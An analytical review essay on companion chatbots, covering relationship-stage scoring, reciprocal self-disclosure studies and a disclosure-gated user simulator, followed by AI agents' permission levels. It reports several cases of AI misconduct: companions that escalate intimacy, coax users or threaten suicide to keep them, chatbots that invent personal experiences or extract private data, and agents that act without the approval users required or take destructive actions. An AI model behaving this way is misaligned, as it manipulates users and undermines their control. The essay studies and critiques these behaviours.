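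Requiring every score to pass holds back more people who should move on. If each score is correct 80% of the time for a user who qualifies, and the errors are independent, she would pass a two-score rule 64% of the time and a three-score rule only 51% of the time. With a companion, holding her back does little harm because she can qualify after a later session, whereas an unwelcome question about her childhood is harder to take back. The argument for strictness would be even stronger if a stage let the companion spend her money.

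A single number might also hide useful information. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) argues from theories of human relationships that familiarity, depth of disclosure and people's judgements of a partner may change at different rates. The ratings of Study Bot fit that idea, since engagement and depth of disclosure changed in different ways.

But separate scores protect the user only if they measure different things. All three of Sedoshkin's scores come from the same logs, and a long, warm message might well raise all of them. If they rise together, requiring all three is not much stricter than requiring one.

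The published rules make little use of the separate scores. Trust appears in every rule, depth in one and engagement in none. The first two moves depend only on the trust score and a minimum number of sessions.

To reach stage 4, a user must already be disclosing at a depth of 7 out of 10, so users have to confide in the companion before it becomes closer, much as they seem to in Grok. The depth condition may do little to slow some users down. Hwang and colleagues note that people often tell chatbots highly personal things that they would not tell another person. Someone like that could meet the depth threshold on the first night, and then only the trust scores and session minimums would slow their progress.

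The woman who wants to talk about her mother might be ready to talk in depth straight away, while the chatbot is still following instructions written for a new acquaintance. Safety filters for self-harm override those instructions, but ordinary grief would not trigger the filters. If the instructions strictly limit the depth of conversation, the chatbot could change the subject when she brings up her mother.

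### When the scores fall

The same software looks for signs that a relationship is getting worse. It combines five of them into a risk score from 0 to 10:

$$R = 3.0\,T + 2.5\,E + 2.0\,F + 1.5\,A + 1.0\,C$$

*T*, *E* and *F* are the declines in trust, engagement and frequency of use over recent sessions. *A* reflects how often the user has avoided topics, and *C* reflects the number of conflicts. Each runs from 0 to 1. The system considers the relationship healthy if the combined score is below 2 and monitors it from 2 upwards. It prepares a recovery script at 4 and starts one at 6. From 8, it treats the situation as critical and may limit its messages.

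The weights suggest that the system is largely for keeping users active, since engagement and frequency together carry 4.5 points, against 3 for trust. Suppose a user starts a demanding job and has little time to chat, so that *E* and *F* both reach 1. Her risk score is 4.5, though nothing has gone wrong between her and the companion. If she also avoids old topics, the score reaches 6 and a recovery script begins. Another user might quarrel with the companion at every session but keep coming back. Conflict alone gives him a risk score of 1, which counts as healthy. The quarrels would probably lower his trust score too, but if it has always been low, there is no decline to detect.

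The recovery scripts are fairly restrained. When a relationship has just begun to cool, the chatbot acknowledges the distance, asks what would help and softens its tone. If the relationship cools further, the chatbot lets the user choose the topics. When the user has almost left, it sends one thoughtful message and then respects her silence. After a serious incident, it apologises at once, pauses and makes a concrete change.

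The system counts a repair script as successful if smoothed trust rises by 0.5, or engagement by 2 points, within three to seven days. Both thresholds are easy to meet. The latest session makes up 30% of the smoothed score, so a single session scoring 1.7 points above the running average raises it by 0.5. Because a rise in engagement is sufficient by itself, the system can also record a successful repair when trust has not recovered at all.

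### The evaluation

Sedoshkin tested the system in simulated conversations with scripted users and in a four-week pilot with real users. The pilot's three arms used an ordinary chatbot, the system without its recovery scripts, and the full system. The number of participants is unknown because the table that should list it for each arm still has placeholders. The same table gives medians of 12, 13 and 14 sessions per user, respectively.

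The main result is that 8.4% of relationships were in decline (stages 6 to 9) with the full system, compared with 13.5% with the ordinary chatbot and 10.3% with the system without its recovery scripts. At any given time, users of the full system also lapsed at a rate about 38% lower (hazard ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.80).

Many of the paper's other figures contradict one another.

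| Result | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, trust | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Average error, engagement | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average error, disclosure depth | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with human ratings, engagement | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Predicting decline (AUROC) | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Success of the acknowledgement script | 64% | 60.3% |
| Average sessions to recover | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Reduction in decline due to recovery scripts | 24% | 18% (from the rates above) |

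Some of these differences would matter to anyone using the system. AUROC is the chance that a relationship heading for decline gets a higher risk score than one that is not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.91 would be very good, but perfect prediction of human behaviour usually means something has gone wrong, such as testing on simulated users whose declines follow a script. The engagement score would be a decent guide to what human raters see if the correlation were 0.78 but a poor one if it were 0.34, which matters because engagement makes up a quarter of the risk score.

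The design of the pilot is also unclear. Sedoshkin writes that each user was randomly assigned to one arm, but also that the arms rotated weekly. If people did switch, a week of the full system could have affected how they behaved with the ordinary chatbot afterwards. The confidence interval for leaving is also surprisingly narrow. By the usual approximation, an interval that narrow would require about 235 departures across the two arms, so the pilot would have needed at least that many people unless some of the departures came from simulated users. Sedoshkin does not make clear which results came from real users and which from simulated ones.

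Even if the numbers were consistent, the main result would be partly circular. An ordinary chatbot has no relationship stages, so the finding that 13.5% of its relationships were in decline requires applying the companion system's rules to its conversations. The system's recovery scripts aim to raise the scores that those rules use. The pilot may therefore show only that the system can improve its own indicators. The figures for people leaving are less vulnerable to this problem, because whether a user leaves doesn't depend on the system's rules.

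### What the trust score leaves out

Sedoshkin's first score is called trust, but it measures how warm and open a user seems. The human ratings used to check it have the same limit, because trained annotators produced them by reading the conversations. Neither method includes users' own reports of whether they trust the companion, which a questionnaire would collect.

A bigger problem is that the trust score doesn't measure whether the companion deserves trust. None of its inputs covers whether the companion's answers are correct, whether it is honest, or what the company does with users' data, so the score can rise while the system's trustworthiness stays the same or gets worse. Suppose the woman facing eviction asks for her deadline and the companion gives her the wrong date in a kind message. If she thanks it warmly, her politeness and gratitude raise the score, and the companion may move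 to a stage that allows it to be more personal with her before she discovers the mistake.

Designers could make unlocking depend partly on the companion's own conduct. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a research tool in which a simulated user reveals more only when the chatbot has earned it, and can become guarded again. A commercial system could likewise hold back a new stage until it had passed checks on accuracy and privacy. These checks would take more work than counting polite messages, and many personal conversations have no correct answer to check against.

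The score does not distinguish trust from emotional dependence either. A person who cannot get through the evening without her companion is likely to talk to it often, warmly and very openly, as an ideal user would.

When a user leaves, it counts against the system almost regardless of the reason. Suppose the bereaved woman talks to her companion every night through the winter, and by spring she is sleeping better and seeing friends again. Her engagement and frequency of use fall, her risk score climbs to 4.5, and the software prepares to win her back. The evaluation would count her departure as churn, which a better system is supposed to reduce, though a human counsellor might well regard it as a success. Sedoshkin provides for a "graceful termination", but only when attempts to win the user back fail, and the evaluation doesn't measure whether people were better off for having left.

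### The case for pacing

Even so, there is a good argument for some of Sedoshkin's rules. The chatbot should never go deeper than the user has gone, and it may not take a sensitive topic further unless the user raises it first. Users can pause or erase its memory and opt out of recovery messages, and the chatbot stops after one attempt to win someone back.

Commercial companions often do the opposite. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared chat excerpts. The companions escalated the relationship without being asked, coaxed people to keep talking and claimed to need their care. Some started unwanted sexual interactions, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited online and contacted some people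 who had posted publicly about their experiences, so their sample may overrepresent dramatic relationships and can't show how common this behaviour is. A companion that followed Sedoshkin's rules would not escalate uninvited or plead with someone who had gone quiet.

The minimum number of sessions also has a benefit, because it stops the companion from becoming intensely personal for the first few days, however enthusiastic a new user is at first. This gives her time to notice whether it forgets things, flatters her or gives bad advice, if she is able to check the advice.

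How far the user leads is less certain. The chatbot has a goal for the week and a list of suggested questions for the day. If it gently asks a user about her family and she answers, she has gone deeper and the chatbot is free to follow. It would be within the rules, but the direction would have come from its script. A stricter version would also drop the depth requirement for stage 4, so that users never had to confide to move forward.

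Another option is to let users set the level of intimacy themselves. The companion app Nastia (2025) announced in a June update that users could choose a level from "shy & reserved" to "bold & passionate". They don't have to talk for longer to unlock a level, and someone like Carlos could turn it down. But the app doesn't pace the change, so a lonely person could choose the boldest setting within minutes of signing up. A system could combine the two approaches by moving slowly towards a maximum that the user sets and can lower at any time. Sedoshkin's pilot did not test this combination.

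## What leads a person to disclose more to a chatbot, and what can the chatbot disclose in return?

Sedoshkin's companion waits for the user to confide before it becomes more personal. Other designs have the chatbot confide first. They rely on reciprocity, the tendency of people to reveal more about themselves when the other party has just done so. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021) describes this pattern in online forums, where replies tended to match the posts they answered in how much information, thought and especially feeling they revealed. Someone who confesses a fear takes a risk, so the listener may feel trusted or feel that they owe something back. A chatbot risks nothing, so its confessions may not have the same effect.

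People also confide in chatbots for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot reveals. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews an experiment in which people were more willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a human because they believed a machine handles information more securely. In other work it reviews, small talk increased disclosure, and a chatbot that used active listening got better answers than one that gave generic replies. A physical body may matter too. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) compared a robot with a text chatbot, both running therapy exercises. Over the study, highly intimate statements of feeling and opinion became more common with the robot and less common with the chatbot.

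### When the chatbot confides first

An experiment found that people do reciprocate, but only a little. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany exchanged answers to set questions with an unseen partner. Some partners' answers came from real students, and the rest came from Google's language model PaLM 2, which had generated six student biographies and answered in character. In the first of two studies, everyone believed the partner was human.

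On personal questions, the AI's answers scored 38.0 for self-disclosure and the human answers 32.3. The measure counts words about the self, emotions and social life. Participants' own answers scored 34.8 with an AI partner and 33.3 with a human one, a gap about a quarter as large. The type of partner explained only 2.4% of the variation in how much participants disclosed. Participants felt closer to the AI, rating their closeness 4.48 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the human partner.

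Those answers came from six AI characters and six people, who may have differed in other ways besides how much they disclosed. Word count also doesn't measure how personal an answer is. More importantly, these participants thought they were answering a person. In the second study, people who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it (3.72 against 4.17).

In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for reciprocity from one message to the next. They randomly assigned people with career worries to one of three versions of a chatbot and analysed the conversations of 170 of them. One version disclosed nothing about itself. Another made generic remarks such as "I've felt that too". The third took on an invented life story that matched the user's worry. For example, a computer science student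 anxious about finding work might talk to a "junior researcher at an AI startup". The table shows how often the user's next message was deeply personal.

| Version of the chatbot | After a deep disclosure by the chatbot | After its other replies |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | – | 37.7% |
| Generic remarks | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Matching life story | 62.0% | 24.9% |

The chatbot's generic remarks made no real difference to what users said next and did little for rapport. The life story raised rapport, and users were far more likely to confide straight after the chatbot had. But they confided less than other users after its other replies. They would have confided more overall than users of the plain chatbot only if over a third of their chatbot's replies had been deep disclosures, and more than users of the generic version only if about half had been. The life story may therefore have had more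 effect on when users confided than on how much they confided. Users also chose their chatbot's character from five options, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may itself have made the chatbot seem more relevant.

A chatbot's disclosures may affect users more over time. An earlier experiment by Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues, which Oh and colleagues cite, found that a chatbot's disclosures did increase users' own, and that its users opened up more deeply over repeated conversations.

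### When confiding backfires

A chatbot that talks about its feelings can also put people off. In *Designing Mental Health Chatbots*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Shan (2025) asked 94 people to play a student at risk of expulsion. Each talked to one of three versions of a scripted chatbot, which disclosed nothing, offered facts, or claimed feelings and experiences of its own. (The abstract implies that everyone tried all three versions, but the method and statistics fit a design in which each person tried only one.) After each of five prompts, participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to disclose something, such as their worst fears.

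| Measure | No disclosure | Factual | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to disclose during the chat | 2.97 | 3.27 | 3.12 |
| Trust and comfort | 3.26 | 3.49 | 3.18 |
| Change in willingness to share health information | +0.32 | +0.20 | −0.29 |

Only the differences in the last row were statistically significant. Shan's test statistics imply that the version of the chatbot explained about 9% of the variation in that measure, and about 2% of the variation in willingness during the chat. The 9% is hard to interpret because the questions beforehand were about chatbots in general and those afterwards were about this chatbot, so the "change" partly compares two different things. Participants also never typed anything personal, because the software filled in their replies. Only 44% of those with the factual version recognised it as factual.

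Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, suggest that such results may be mixed because the depth of a chatbot's disclosure interacts with its appearance. They gave 193 Korean students a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure. Its picture was either a faceless robotic device or a photograph of a woman. Cure presented a painful experience as plain fact, as something another person had told it in counselling, or as something it had suffered itself.

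When Cure had the robotic picture, intimacy ratings rose from 3.25 out of 7 for plain fact to 4.21 for the second-hand story, then fell when Cure claimed the pain as its own. Trust followed a similar pattern. When Cure had the photograph, ratings generally rose as the disclosures became deeper. The interaction between picture and depth explained about 9% of the variation in intimacy and 7% in trust, after allowing for the other factors. Students did not find the deepest disclosures more inappropriate, so inappropriateness is unlikely to explain the drop. Jang and colleagues think people find it unsettling when an obvious machine claims to feel.

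The peak in ratings needs some caution because it occurred in the group that saw the robotic picture and heard the second-hand story, the only group from which Jang and colleagues removed people. They removed 21 because of an unusual burst of responses. The experiment also cannot show whether students would have told Cure more, because it measured trust as belief in Cure's competence and students replied by pressing buttons.

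### A simulated user who holds back

Researchers often have a language model play the user when they compare dozens of companion chatbots, because it is hard to get hundreds of people to confide in each one. These simulated users tend to volunteer private details too readily, and a chatbot can score well just by asking a lot of questions.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* uses a disclosure gate, which makes the simulated user withhold material until the companion's behaviour has earned it. Each simulated user has a list of things they might say. Each item has a depth of surface (facts), mid (feelings) or core (deep vulnerability), and sits behind one of five gates that open in order.

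| Level | Gate | What opens it | Deepest material allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opening | Always open | Surface |
| 1 | Asked or natural | A relevant open question, or the topic comes up naturally | Surface |
| 2 | Felt heard | One accurate reflection of what the user said or felt, without judging or pressing advice | Mid |
| 3 | Felt safe | At least two exchanges in a row like that | Mid |
| 4 | Earned deep trust | The companion has also heard a mid-level disclosure without avoiding it or lecturing | Core |

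An open gate allows a disclosure but does not require it, and some items may never be disclosed. The companion cannot see the list or the level. A language model sorts each of the companion's replies into one of eight classes, and a fixed rule then updates the level.

| Class of reply | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Makes the user feel heard | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Makes the user feel safe | Rises from 2 to 3, otherwise no change |
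| Earns deep trust | Rises from 3 to 4, otherwise no change |
| Sustains existing warmth | No change |
| Bland (a platitude, a change of subject, a logistical question) | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Rushes into advice | No change |
| Touches one of the user's listed sore points | Falls by 1, but not below 0 |
| Judges or lectures | Falls by 1, but not below 0 |

The last two classes also count as a rupture. After either one, the simulated user becomes guarded about the item it had begun to disclose, and may joke, play it down or reply coldly.

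One of the simulated users complains that their parents keep pushing them to meet marriage prospects. If the companion recognises how wearing the repeated pressure must be, the level rises to 2, and the user may admit to wanting a partner after all. If the companion keeps the conversation on that feeling, the level rises to 3, and the user may say that they are not over their last relationship. If the companion listens to this without trying to fix it, the level reaches 4, and the user could reveal a fear of not being good enough and ending up alone.

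If the companion next lectures the user, saying they should have got over that relationship by now, the level falls from 4 to 3. One reply that earns deep trust would restore it, though the user may still be guarded. If the companion instead offers a platitude, such as that these things have a way of working out, the level falls from 4 to 1, which under this rule is the same drop as three lectures in a row. The user goes back to sharing surface facts, and the companion needs three good replies in the right order to return to level 4.

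### Should a platitude cost more than a lecture?

This asymmetry seems wrong for most conversations between people. A friend who answers a confession with a cliché is disappointing, but people usually forgive the odd clumsy reply, whereas a lecture can make them regret having spoken. The class of bland replies is also very broad. If the woman whose mother died says she cannot face clearing the house, and the companion asks when the lease ends, that logistical question could count as bland, but she might take it as a sign that someone was paying attention.

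There is still a reason to penalise blandness. Without a penalty, a companion could reach the top level, then give empty replies for the rest of the conversation and keep its access to the user's deepest disclosures. A bland reply also does less lasting damage under the rule, since it causes no rupture and leaves the user no more guarded. But dropping one level at a time, or waiting for two bland replies in a row, would also prevent a companion from keeping that access while giving empty replies.

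*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* acknowledges that neither theory nor data supports this choice. It also calls the rule's behaviour at the bottom a defect, because at level 1 a bland reply has no effect while a lecture still lowers the level by one. To see whether their finding about the timing of disclosures depended on the rule, the researchers replayed 999 real conversations under four versions of it. For each version, they measured how many standard deviations separated the real order of events from randomly shuffled orders. The result was 19.8 under the current rule, 19.7 when a bland reply lowered the level by one, 9.4 when only two bland replies in a row counted, and 2.8 when blandness had no effect. The finding therefore holds under a milder rule, but the first two results are so close that they give no reason to prefer the harsher version.

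Classification errors make the harsh rule riskier. When two language models classified the same 3,000 replies, they chose the same class only 51% of the time. At the top level, classifying a reply as "bland" rather than "sustains existing warmth" makes a difference of three levels.

### What the simulator found about companions

The simulator was built to play the user in a public ranking of companions. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) had 28 language models hold 20-turn conversations with each of 500 simulated users, in English and in Chinese. Three of the models also judged all 28 on ten abilities, such as recognising emotions and challenging the user when appropriate. The gate separately recorded which replies had earned disclosure.

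On average, the deepest material that companions reached fell well short of the core, scoring between 0.96 and 1.43 on a scale where surface is 0, mid is 1 and core is 2. Only about 2% of their replies earned deep trust. Models designed for role play ranked near the bottom, and a common failing was to offer warmth in place of support. In one of Liu and colleagues' illustrations, a woman is terrified of her coming marriage. The warmest reply, which calls her "sweetheart" and assures her that the couple will be happy, closes the gate to deeper disclosure, while a plainer reply that recognises her fear of losing her say opens it.

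The average depth reached doesn't separate companions well, though. In English, GPT-5.5 opened or held a gate with 38.9% of its replies and GPT-4o with 12.3%, but their average depths were similar, at 1.31 and 1.16. Across all the models, the correlation between depth and the overall quality score was only 0.25, which may be partly because the depths vary so little.

### How much depends on the gate?

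*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* tested the gate by putting 12 of the companion systems through conversations with 100 simulated users, then repeating the exercise with different simulators. Some simulators were trained without being told which gate each item sat behind, but the training conversations still showed users opening up to good companions and retreating from bad ones.

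| Simulator | Correlation with the reference ranking | Change in the companions' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 0.986 | – |
| Large, with gate information | 0.993 | None detected |
| Large, without it | 0.888 | None detected |
| Small, with gate information | 0.853 | None detected |
| Small, without it | 0.923 | Not tested directly |
| GPT-5.1, given instructions only | 0.972 | All 12 rose, by about 0.52 points |

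The agreement of 0.993 is as high as anyone could expect, since the original simulator's agreement with itself was only 0.986. But it shows that one simulator reproduced another's ranking, with the same language model as judge. Liu and colleagues had no human ranking to compare with, so the figure doesn't show whether people would rank the companions in the same order.

The researchers conclude that the gate is "load-bearing". Removing the gate information moved some companions three places in the ranking at both simulator sizes, while rerunning the original simulator moved none by more than one. However, the small simulator agreed better with the reference ranking without the gate information. Some of the three-place shifts could also come from chance differences in training, which rerunning a finished simulator doesn't measure.

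The example conversations affected the simulator's behaviour much more. The researchers measured how often the same simulated user shared feelings with a good companion but only facts with a bad one. A score of 1 means always, and 0 means no overall difference. A simulator trained only on the constructed conversations scored 0.61. One trained only on real conversations scored 0.08, perhaps because they included few good companions to learn from. Raters judged the companion good in only 2.28% of those conversations.

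### Do real people follow the gate?

In the 999 real conversations, all in Chinese, people were more likely to say something deep after the companion had opened a gate, but it is not clear that opening more gates led to deeper disclosure. The adjusted coefficient for that link was initially 0.490. However, the same language model had labelled both sides of each conversation in a single pass, so its labels for the companion could have influenced its labels for the user. When it labelled the two sides separately, the coefficient fell to 0.150, with a confidence interval that included zero. With a separate rating of the whole conversation, it was 0.018.

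In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, simulated users reached the deepest level of disclosure in 20% of conversations, compared with 31% and 37% in two groups of real users. One likely reason for the gap is that some people confide in an AI before it has earned their trust, as some new Replika users did. The paper acknowledges that its simulation leaves this out, because simulated users disclose more only when the chatbot earns it. The researchers selected real conversations with deep material available, so the percentages for real users don't describe users in general.

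Five members of the project team also tried to tell the simulator's messages from real ones. They mistook its message for the real person's 37.8% of the time, where 50% would have meant that they couldn't tell the difference. They found the simulator more lifelike than GPT-5.3, choosing it in 68.3% of comparisons. When they sorted items by depth, their majority verdict matched the original label for 77% of surface items but only 35% of core items, close to the 33% expected from guessing. If people can't agree on what counts as core, it is hard to know what a companion has failed to reach.

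A simulator can test different companions on the same users without exposing anyone to a bad one, but its users respond according to a stated rule that people may not follow. For example, Liu and colleagues found that companions that could stay with uncertainty, instead of hurrying to a solution, drew deeper disclosures from simulated users. That may be true of people, but the simulated users had learned to open up to much the same behaviour. The simulator also doesn't show that disclosing more is good for people.

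### What can a chatbot honestly disclose?

A simulated user has a list of secrets written in advance, but a companion chatbot that "opens up" has none to reveal unless a designer has given it some. It may invent a painful memory because the conversation seems to call for one, then invent a different memory for the next user. In social penetration theory, deeper disclosure gives the other person access to something that already existed, whereas here the user may share a real secret and receive an invented one in return.

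Many of the chatbots' disclosures in the experiments were false. Shan's emotional chatbot told people that talking to friends or family had helped it more than it expected. Even the factual version claimed to have supported many people in similar situations, though it was a script written for the study. Whether a language model has anything like feelings is an open question, but it has not struggled at a job or been cut off from its family. Oh and colleagues warn that in sensitive areas such as mental health, invented experiences could create undue trust and discourage people from seeking professional help. They consider the risk lower in their own test, which covered only career worries.

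False intimacy is also useful to someone who wants a user's personal information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to extract personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. Users could therefore disclose more to a companion chatbot because it is supportive or because it is good at extracting information.

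Some of a chatbot's statements about itself can be checked, such as claims that it remembers the user or has come to understand them. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) built a companion chatbot, Lita, and ran it for about a month with nine colleagues at a Japanese company. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, they checked Lita's description of itself against users' ratings, its logs and its source code.

Lita was supposed to have three kinds of long-lasting memory: facts about each user, observations of the user's habits, and a diary of how it was changing. All 253 facts survived. In the other two, new entries were meant to reinforce similar old ones but never did. The software judged entries similar if they shared at least three words, and it used spaces to tell words apart. Japanese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match.

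As a result, Lita discarded 73.6% of its 402 observations about users. It kept 12 of 61 observations about its most talkative user and 10 of 15 about its least talkative. Much of that gap comes from a limit of 12 observations per user, but if matching had worked, repeated observations could have strengthened old entries instead of pushing them out.

| Claim | What users thought | What the records showed |
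|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% of the rating scale | Supported: words about sound appeared in 18.2% of its unprompted messages and 3.5% of users' messages |
| Lita remembered past conversations | 66.7% | Supported: it kept the facts and reused some |
| Lita understood the user's interests | 50.0% | The mechanism for building up understanding never worked |
| Lita changed through its conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | The mechanism for lasting change never worked |

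Ikeda and Ishikawa don't conclude that the last two claims were lies. They leave open whether Lita understood people a little, since it still used the observations it had kept, and whether it had changed in some other way. Nine colleagues are too few to show how users in general judge such claims. The questionnaire was also anonymous, so nobody could match a person's ratings to what Lita had stored about them.

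Still, the audit shows why users can't answer these questions themselves. They can notice when a companion remembers their sister's name, but not the hundreds of observations it has discarded. Lita's users could ask for a list of its current memories, but the list didn't show what was missing. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that companies report how much a companion stores, combines and discards.

A chatbot could tell the user some of this, along with who can read the conversation. None of these experiments tested whether people would confide more in return. If the bereaved woman's chatbot tells her it has lost a mother too, it is making that up. It could truthfully tell her which details it has saved from last night's conversation and that the company can read them. She might then reasonably decide to tell it less.

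## How does trust turn into permission for an AI agent to act?

A person who confides in a chatbot takes a risk with what she tells it. If she lets an AI agent act for her, she also takes a risk with what it does. An agent is an AI system with tools for actions such as running code, sending messages or changing a calendar. Giving an agent permission to act is a form of reliance, and users can grant that permission in steps. Suppose the woman facing eviction connects an agent to her email and calendar.

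| Step | What the agent does about her appeal | When she can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Drafts the form and leaves her to send it | Before she sends it |
| Act after approval | Shows her the form and sends it once she agrees | Before she agrees |
| Act and report | Sends the form, then tells her | Afterwards, if she can undo it |
| Act alone | Sends the form without telling her | Only if she happens to find out |

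The biggest change comes between the second and third steps, when she goes from preventing mistakes to repairing them. That hardly matters for a calendar reminder, which she can delete, but she can't take back an email to her landlord.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sets out a similar scale based on the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a limited one can run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined task. A company's upgrade to a better model is therefore not by itself a reason to supervise the agent less.

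### One task at a time

Permission should be specific to a task because tasks differ in how reliably the agent does them and how much harm an error would do. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) gives the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but reviews every change to the application itself. If the agent starts making mistakes in the tests, the developer can begin reviewing those too. If permission were hard to withdraw, the agent would keep acting on trust it had already lost. Permission differs in this way from relationship levels in companion apps, which mostly go up.

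People often grant an agent much more permission than a task needs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write rules that allow certain commands to run without asking for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed a whole programming language, such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can do almost anything a command can.

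Broad permission matters partly because agents tend to do more than people want. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, and a language model labelled 43.4% of them "overeagerness" and 17.2% destructive actions. Only 3.4% of the reports described severe harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did as it was told, so the figures don't measure how often agents overstep. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* points out that an agent with less oversight also has more room to misread what its user meant.

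### New and experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how permission changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

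Users can give an agent more freedom and also interrupt it more often, because both are part of the same way of supervising. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one and so seldom needs to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong.

The switch to automatic approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if users interrupt far more often in automatically approved sessions than in others. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns and automatic approval goes from exactly 20% of sessions to 40%. For the switch alone to raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and 1% in the rest. More likely, experienced users also interrupt for other reasons, such as harder tasks or a better sense of when something is going wrong.

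Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but users also interrupt for other reasons. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start. The data cover only one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, where mistakes are often easy to spot and reverse.

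### When approval is only a click

Someone who approves each action may still not be supervising much. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

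The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that users pay less attention to approval requests when they are frequent. A user who approves every request has formally granted only "act after approval" but has little more control than someone who reads a report afterwards.

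Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, though Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Auto mode can also withdraw permission before the user notices a problem. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

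Auto mode also makes usage data harder to interpret. It became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. A new user whose agent acts without asking may trust it, or may never have opened the settings.

### Correct results, wrong permission

A study by Oh, Do and colleagues tested whether an agent can lose trust by overstepping even when its work is faultless. Thirty people, mostly students and all familiar with language models, read four simulated logs of an agent's week and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before booking a review session. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it books a free slot without asking and then reports what it has done. In other logs, the user has told the agent to go ahead, but it keeps asking anyway.

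The agent always got the bookings, orders and deliveries right, so its competence was constant. It varied only in whether it respected the user's stated preference about when to act.

Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent stopped respecting the preference, and rose by only 1.27 when it began respecting it again. In logs with a single lapse in the middle, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though participants rated the appropriateness of the agent's final action 4.71 out of 5.

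Oh, Do and colleagues conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. But a user who judged the agent only by its record would also regain only part of their trust. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, divides the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. This puts the chance that the agent will respect the preference next time at 67% after one success, 50% after a success and a lapse, and 60% after a further success. By day 7 the agent has ignored its instructions once in three tries, so a user has good reason to trust it less than on day 2.

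Participants were also much readier to forgive an unnecessary question than an unauthorised action. They chose between an agent that finished all the work but ignored the user's preference about approval and one that respected the preference but left out a detail, such as the translation of one phrase. If the user had asked to approve actions first, participants chose the agent that respected the preference 68.3% of the time. If the user had told the agent to go ahead, they chose it only 15.0% of the time.

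The participants were readers who imagined themselves as the user. They saw the instruction more than once, and in the questionnaire they repeatedly judged whether the agent had been right to act or to ask. An actual user might not notice during a busy week that the agent had made a correct booking without her approval, or she might be glad it had.

The same project suggests that automated ratings would miss this kind of failure. Two language models rated how much simulated users would trust various agents. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with how well the agents did their tasks, but at only 0.23 with how often the agents acted at the level the user preferred. A company that gave agents more permission based on these ratings would mostly be rewarding competence.

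### Evidence of ability and evidence of integrity

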